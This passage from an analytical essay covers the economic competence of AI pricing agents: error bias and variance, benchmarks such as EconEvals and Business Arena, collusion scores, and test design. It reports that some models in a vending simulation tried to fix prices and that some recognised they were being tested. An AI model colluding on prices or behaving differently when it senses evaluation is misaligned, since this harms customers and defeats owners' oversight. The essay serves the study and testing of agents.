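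If that pattern holds for pricing, it weakens the argument that shared errors would cause systemic harm, because independent errors largely average out across shops. This need not conflict with the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, which comes from multiple-choice questions, while Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long tasks. Quoting a single price may be more like answering a multiple-choice question, and running a shop for a year may be more like a long task.

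The link between bias and bad goals doesn't hold well in pricing. The agent with the wrong demand slope charges $7.55 every time, so its error is all bias, but its goal is the one the shop wants. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM makes this objection about the bowl experiment, where the smaller models had a lot of bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim. One of the researchers questioned the distinction in the comments, since a lack of ability can itself produce a consistent tendency. The distinction still matters to the shop's owner, because better demand data would fix the wrong slope but not a wrong goal.

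RobertM also objects that the measure of incoherence is only a ratio, so it doesn't show how large or harmful the errors are. An agent whose prices scatter by a cent around $6.30 is completely incoherent by this measure, but it loses a tenth of a cent per period. The researchers agreed that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligent AI, and that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. They stood by the result that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer.

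The explanation for that result is also disputed. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter answers to the same question to separate the effect of long reasoning from that of difficult questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this isn't enough, because a short argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long argument could support any of them. The inconsistency would then come from the question rather than the model.

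*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is the critique closest to the argument about pricing. It argues that careless agents with decent values are currently a more pressing danger than agents with bad values. It also argues that "incoherence" covers three different problems, since an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly because of its values. It predicts that losing track of information causes most of the inconsistency, but its evidence is mainly the writer's experience with coding agents.

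The real shops offer some support for this classification. The agent in the Stockholm café probably forgot some of its earlier orders, and the one in Anthropic's office did better after Anthropic made it research prices before quoting them, among other changes. The critique proposes a similar test. If an agent behaves well once it sees the missing information just before it decides, its values were probably not the problem.

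### What greater skill changes

The strongest general objection to the argument is that pricing scores have been improving from year to year, so current errors may not last. This objection applies more to some kinds of harm than to others. If an agent that charges $7 learns to charge $6.30, the shop gains $4.90 and customers gain $23.45. If the agent had been charging $5.60, the shop would gain the same amount, but customers would lose $28.35. The leading agents in Bazaar mostly charged too little, so better pricing in a similar market could leave customers worse off.

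Greater skill may also change which errors remain. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper about expert services, assumes, partly from the results of Kim and colleagues, that progress removes errors specific to one model faster than errors that models share. If so, shared errors can make up a growing share of the loss even as the harm they cause shrinks. Suppose they cause half of the loss, and progress then halves that part while removing 90% of the rest. Shared errors now cause 83% of the remaining loss, but they cause half as much loss as before.

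As agents improve, their owners may trust them with more money. Zillow's revenue from selling homes in the third quarter of 2021 was more than six times that of a year earlier, so the same percentage error affected far more money. If an agent's error rate halves while its budget grows sixfold, the expected loss triples. People could also check less often when they see fewer mistakes, so the remaining mistakes would do damage for longer.

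Skill at pricing can't make up for a badly chosen goal. Hägele and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. In the first, the model fails to do what training rewarded, and in the second, training rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that the second kind will dominate as models improve. If the shop's owner carelessly asks for maximum revenue instead of maximum profit, a more skilled agent will settle on the wrong price of $5 sooner.

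Some harm to customers requires skill. In Rawat's market, customers lose 11 per round if two inept agents both charge 5 instead of the competitive price of 4, and 15.75 if two capable agents avoid competing and charge the monopoly price of 5.50. Some of the stronger models in the vending simulation did try to fix prices, whereas in the bargaining experiments sellers lost money when a weaker model represented them. An agent that keeps prices high by avoiding competition is not making a pricing error from its owner's point of view, so making it more competent would not remove the harm.

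## How to test economic competence

Before giving an agent any money, an owner can test it to find out which errors it makes. There are three kinds of tests among those described so far: textbook questions, simulated markets where researchers can compute the best price, and open-ended simulated businesses. The more closely a test resembles a real business, the harder it is to say what the agent should have done.

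### What each kind of test shows

| | Textbook question | Market with a computable best price | Open-ended business |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Apply the facts in the question | Discover demand by setting prices | Choose products, suppliers, prices and much else |
| Best possible result | Known | Known to the researcher only | Unknown |
| What a low score shows | The agent got this calculation wrong | How much profit it missed, and when | The business did badly, for whatever reason |
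| What a high score leaves open | Whether the agent would find the facts itself | Whether it can also handle stock, cash and permits | Whether a much better result was possible |

Pan and colleagues say the central tension in business simulations is between realism and ease of scoring. Fish and colleagues kept the markets in *EconEvals* simple so that they could compute the best price for every period and compare it with the agent's.

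In an open-ended business, the final profit can't show what an agent did well or badly. In the simulated export shop, MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished within $2,300 of each other, but DeepSeek V4 Pro sold twice as large a share of its stock and paid about $17,000 more in fines. It mainly needed to get its permits, while MiniMax M3 also needed to stop buying goods that didn't sell. Claude Opus 4.8 finished seventh, even though it turned 84% of the customer inquiries it answered into sales, more than any other model.

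An owner can narrow down the fault by giving the same agent all three tests. If it can calculate the best price from a demand formula but can't find that price when the formula is hidden, it probably has trouble experimenting. If it finds the best price in a simple market but charges too little in the full business, it may be leaving out costs it has to look up.

### When a choice shows a preference

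Some economic decisions have no single right answer, such as how much revenue to give up for equal pay. For these, Fish and colleagues use what they call litmus tests, which give a model two conflicting aims without saying how to weigh them. Each test produces three numbers:

- The litmus score measures how the model trades one aim against the other.
- The reliability score measures how consistently it does so.
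- The competency score measures how well it does when it has only one clear aim.

In the patience test described earlier, the litmus score is the interest rate that best fits a model's choices between $100 now and more money later. A perfectly consistent model would take the money now whenever the later amount was below some cutoff, and wait whenever it was above. The reliability score is 1 minus the average gap between the model's actual choices and this pattern, so a model that chose at random would score 0.5. To measure competency, Fish and colleagues tell the model which interest rate the user wants and count how often it chooses correctly.

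Gemini 3 Pro Preview was unusually impatient over short periods. Its choices implied an annual rate of 24.8% when the wait was one month and 9% when it was five years. Its competency score was a perfect 1.00 when rounded to two decimal places, so it is reasonable to read the impatience as a preference rather than a failure to convert monthly returns into annual ones. In one answer, its stated reason was that an extra $5 wasn't worth a month of waiting and keeping track of the debt.

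A similar test measures whether two competing copies of a model set high prices. Each run's score is the price index (0 for the competitive price, 1 for the monopoly price) over the last 50 periods, limited to the range 0 to 1. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores across runs. Competency is calculated from the three runs without a rival.

| Model | Collusion score | Reliability | Competency runs passed |
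|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.73 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look almost the same on the first two measures, and both seem to have a mild, fairly steady tendency to keep prices up. But Gemini 2.5 Pro never settled on the best price when it was the only seller, so its prices against a rival could be mistakes. GPT-4.1 did settle on it, which makes restraint a more plausible explanation for its prices.

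A model whose results were scattered evenly between 0 and 1 would have a reliability score of about 0.71, so GPT-4o's 0.73 is poor. The collusion score is capped at 1, so two sellers who lose money by charging far more than the monopoly price would score the same as a perfect cartel. Three competency runs are also very few, since a model that passes half the time would pass all three one time in eight.

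Passing the competency test doesn't prove collusion either. Bichler and colleagues paired two copies of UCB, a standard learning program, each learning only from its own profit. The copies' prices stayed near the ceiling even after 10 million periods, although UCB has no representation of a rival or a price war. To show that an agent is deliberately protecting high prices, a researcher also has to force a price cut and observe the rival's response, as Tran and Yu did.

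### Checking that the score rewards skill

An agent might do well in a simulated business by exploiting a quirk of the simulator. To check for this in *Business Arena*, Pan and colleagues wrote programs that ran the shop identically except for one habit. One program used the intended skill, another neglected it, and a third took a shortcut or misused it. The table gives their average final worth over ten versions of the market.

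| Skill | Intended use | Neglect | Shortcut or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | $144,069 | $65,816 (buys in bulk blindly) | $80,433 (buys only the cheapest) |
| Reacting to market news | $115,791 | $91,883 (ignores it) | $109,183 (believes every rumor) |
| Allowing for freight and tariffs | $99,899 | about $74,000 (does not choose routes) | $70,267 (focuses on a costly route) |
| Responding to disruptions | $106,693 | $103,106 (ignores them) | $74,264 (chases false leads) |
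| Managing supplier relationships | $104,904 | $105,382 (has no preferred suppliers) | $88,462 (chases discounts) |

They checked pricing in the same way. The program that priced close to the purchase price took 573 orders but lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. The one with an extreme markup kept a 68% margin but took only 48 orders. Full-cost pricing beat both by at least $50,000, so a program could not score well just by selling as much as possible or charging as much as possible.

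The first three rows also support Pan and colleagues' claim that the score rewards business skill. The last two are much weaker evidence. Misusing supplier relationships was expensive, but managing them well earned slightly less than ignoring them, and responding to disruptions added only about $3,600. A high final worth is therefore weak evidence that an agent manages its suppliers well. These checks cover only the shortcuts the researchers thought of. The researchers also used file permissions to stop agents from reading the simulator's code or its hidden data.

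Finding the decision that caused a loss is a separate problem. Pan and colleagues can use their records to trace each gain or loss to the actions that led to it. In one case, they traced a $34.15 loss to an order on which MiniMax M2.5 had ignored a new tariff. But the trace doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If it had charged enough to cover the tariff, the customer might have paid or gone elsewhere.

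Replaying a decision could show how much a single pricing choice cost. The software saves the model's message history, its files and the complete state of the market, so a researcher can restore two copies, change the price in one, and let both continue. Each version needs several replays because the model's later choices are partly random. The replays also need to run long enough for delayed effects to appear. In Pan and colleagues' published example, which uses replay to search for more profitable runs rather than to measure one decision, selecting the best copy every day worked worse than selecting it every five days.

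### A test for a pricing agent

The test below combines the best features of existing tests, none of which covers everything an owner needs to know. It starts from the shop that sells 100 − 10p units at price p, with a few changes to expose particular errors.

| Part of the test | Setup | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward best price | Unit cost of $2.74, so the best price is $6.37 | Any steady overpricing or underpricing |
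| Round best price | Unit cost of $3.00, so the best price is $6.50 | Rounding, if the agent charges $6.50 in both markets |
| New currency | Every amount of money multiplied by ten | Attachment to familiar amounts |
| Irrelevant number | A price ceiling of $12 in some runs and $20 in others | Anchoring |
| Drifting demand | A steady rise, a regular cycle and a sudden change in taste | Failing to notice a change, or misreading it |
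| Rivals | Some fixed, some adaptive, with an occasional forced price cut | Mistaking error for strategy |

The agent should know its goal and how long the run lasts, so that a misunderstanding isn't mistaken for poor judgment. When Gemini 1.5 Pro tried too few options in a purchasing task, Fish and colleagues checked whether it had misunderstood by telling it that it had 100 attempts and that only the best one would count. This did not consistently make it explore more.

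A tester who measures only profit would miss some of these errors. Charging $6.50 instead of $6.37 costs the shop only 17 cents per period, so the tester also has to check the prices. Rawat similarly uses awkward numbers to stress-test a simulation. With values of 37 and 83, the theoretical answer is 55.4, and the simulation produced 55.

The anchoring check compares the prices an agent sets under a $12 price ceiling and a $20 one. No customer would pay more than $10, so neither ceiling should affect the price. If the agent's average price is 40 cents higher with the $20 ceiling, each extra dollar on the ceiling adds an average of 5 cents to the price.

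Efficiency is harder to measure when rivals adapt, because the maximum possible profit then depends on how the agent plays. In Bazaar, Ahmed and colleagues addressed this by recalculating that maximum against the typical competition faced by all the models. Before this adjustment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more efficient than Opus 4.6 at default settings (0.310 to 0.295). Afterward, Opus 4.6 led (0.293 to 0.276). A close ranking can therefore depend on the benchmark, so both results are worth reporting.

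The test also needs to compare the agent with people and simple programs that have the same information. In the scheduling task in *EconEvals*, the agent assigns workers to jobs and is then told some of the problems with its assignment. A simple rule from 1976, which fixes one of those problems at random, scored 76 on the hard level. It beat six of the eight language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 46.

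Bichler and colleagues found that language models made more profit than simple learning programs, largely because they adapted faster. This advantage mostly disappeared against programs that could see their rival's price and knew the demand formula, which let them work out what every possible price would have earned.

Evaluators should run each market many times and look at the worst results as well as the average. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formula that takes an agent's worst result on each task and averages these across tasks. More runs give an agent more chances to fail, so two agents' worst results are comparable only if both had the same number of runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its running costs stay similar. An agent is harder to audit if it reaches the right price by a different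 route in every run, and harder to budget for if its costs are unpredictable.

The results should also include the profit after paying for the model and the effect on customers. Both depend on the complete system, and Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors have to examine more than the model and its prompt. The owner should therefore test the agent with the memory, tools and schedule it will have in the shop, and retest it after changing any of them.

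### Two agents that lose $10

Suppose two agents take the test in the original market, where a unit costs $2.60 and the best price is $6.30. One always charges $7.30. The other charges $5.30 half the time and $7.30 half the time, so its prices average $6.30 with a standard deviation of $1.

The first agent has a bias of $1 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 1. Both lose an average of $10 per period under the loss formula, 10 × (bias² + variance), so they would tie in a ranking by profit.

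| | Always $7.30 | $5.30 or $7.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $10 | $10 |
| Average loss if the shop averages ten suggested prices | $10 | $1 |
| Average loss if the shop takes $1 off every price | $0 | $20 |
| Effect on customers before any repair | lose $32 | gain $5 |

The repair that helps one agent does nothing for the other or makes it worse. If the first agent overprices because it misestimates the slope of demand, its error will change when costs or demand change, and subtracting $1 will no longer fix it. The owner should repeat the test with different costs before relying on the correction.

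A single run can't always distinguish the two agents, because the second charges $7.30 half the time. After ten runs, the chance that it has charged $7.30 every time is about one in a thousand. But the average of its ten prices will typically be about 32 cents away from $6.30 by chance, which makes about $1 of its $10 loss look like bias. Subtracting the variance divided by the number of runs from the estimated squared bias removes this error on average.

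### Easy, familiar and obvious tests

A test stops being useful for ranking models once most of them get nearly everything right. On the basic level of the scheduling task, four models scored a perfect 100, but on the hard level their scores ranged from 36 to 91. If researchers know the best possible result, they can tell when models are approaching it, which they can't do with a vending machine's bank balance because it has no defined maximum. Fish and colleagues can also make their markets harder by adding products, which is much cheaper than writing new questions. They note that $500,000 was spent on rewards for people who contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge.

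An agent can have a nearly perfect average and still have a serious fault. If it prices perfectly in 99 runs and earns nothing in the hundredth, its average efficiency is 99%, but the failed run may matter more to an owner than the other 99.

Developers may also train a model on the test, deliberately or not. Generating new markets at random stops a model from memorizing the best prices, but the model can still learn the test's type of demand formula. The code for *EconEvals* is public, and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the structure of the vending simulation from a paper. A tester could keep at least one type of demand unpublished, such as one in which the highest prices customers will pay cluster at round numbers. If an agent does much better in the published markets than in the unpublished one, it has probably learned the published demand formulas rather than how to set prices.

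Some agents in the vending simulation recognized that they were being tested, and agents that recognize a test may act differently in a real shop. One check is to present the same market twice, once in the style of a benchmark and once as ordinary business records. If the agent's prices differ, neither score reliably predicts what it will do in a real shop.

A small live trial is more convincing. The shop could let the agent set prices for some products, chosen at random, and compare the profit on those products with the profit on the rest. Nobody knows the best price in a real shop, but the shop could try several prices at random to estimate demand, and use that to estimate how much profit the agent missed.

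### How good is good enough

Fish and colleagues suggest that in industries with thin margins, an agent might be worth using only if it consistently scores above 90% or 95%. An assistant that scores 70% on a question-and-answer test can be useful, but an agent with 70% efficiency gives up 30% of the possible profit.

Fixed costs raise the efficiency an agent needs. Suppose the shop pays $125 in rent per period. At the best price, it earns $136.90 before rent and keeps $11.90. An agent with 95% efficiency would leave it with $5.06, less than half as much, and the shop would lose money with an agent below 91.3%. With no rent, 95% might be acceptable, especially if the current manager does worse.

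The standard also has to allow for revenue lost while learning. Even with the best method and stable demand, this loss can be roughly 100 customers' worth out of 10,000. Rawat reports that the worst-case loss is larger if an opponent chooses the customers, because regret then grows with the two-thirds power of their number, or about 460 customers' worth by the same rough measure. A fixed requirement of 99% from the first customer could therefore reject even the best learner.

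*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin, so that an owner can't lower the standard for an agent that has already impressed them. It also recommends keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, so that a high profit can't make up for illegal sales. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that an agent should prove it reliably follows the rules before anyone lets it run a real business.

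The number of successful runs can help to set a spending limit. If an agent has had no serious failure in n independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its starting capital in all ten runs of the export shop, but an agent that loses money in a quarter of its runs would do the same in about 6% of ten-run tests. Lowering the limit to 1% requires about 300 runs without a failure.

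Suppose an owner can accept an expected loss of $50 per run from serious failures, and no failure can cost more than the agent's spending limit. Ten test runs without a serious failure would justify a limit of about $190, and 300 would justify $5,000. This assumes the real shop is no harder than the test. An owner could start well below these limits, require a person to approve large purchases, and raise the limits as live results come in.

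A high efficiency threshold protects customers no better than a spending limit does. The agent that always charges $7.30 has an efficiency of 92.7%, so it would pass a 90% threshold, but its customers would lose $32 per period, nearly half of what they gain from buying at the best price. An owner who cares only about profit has little reason to add a separate minimum for customers' gains, so a regulator or the marketplace where the agent sells would probably have to set one.
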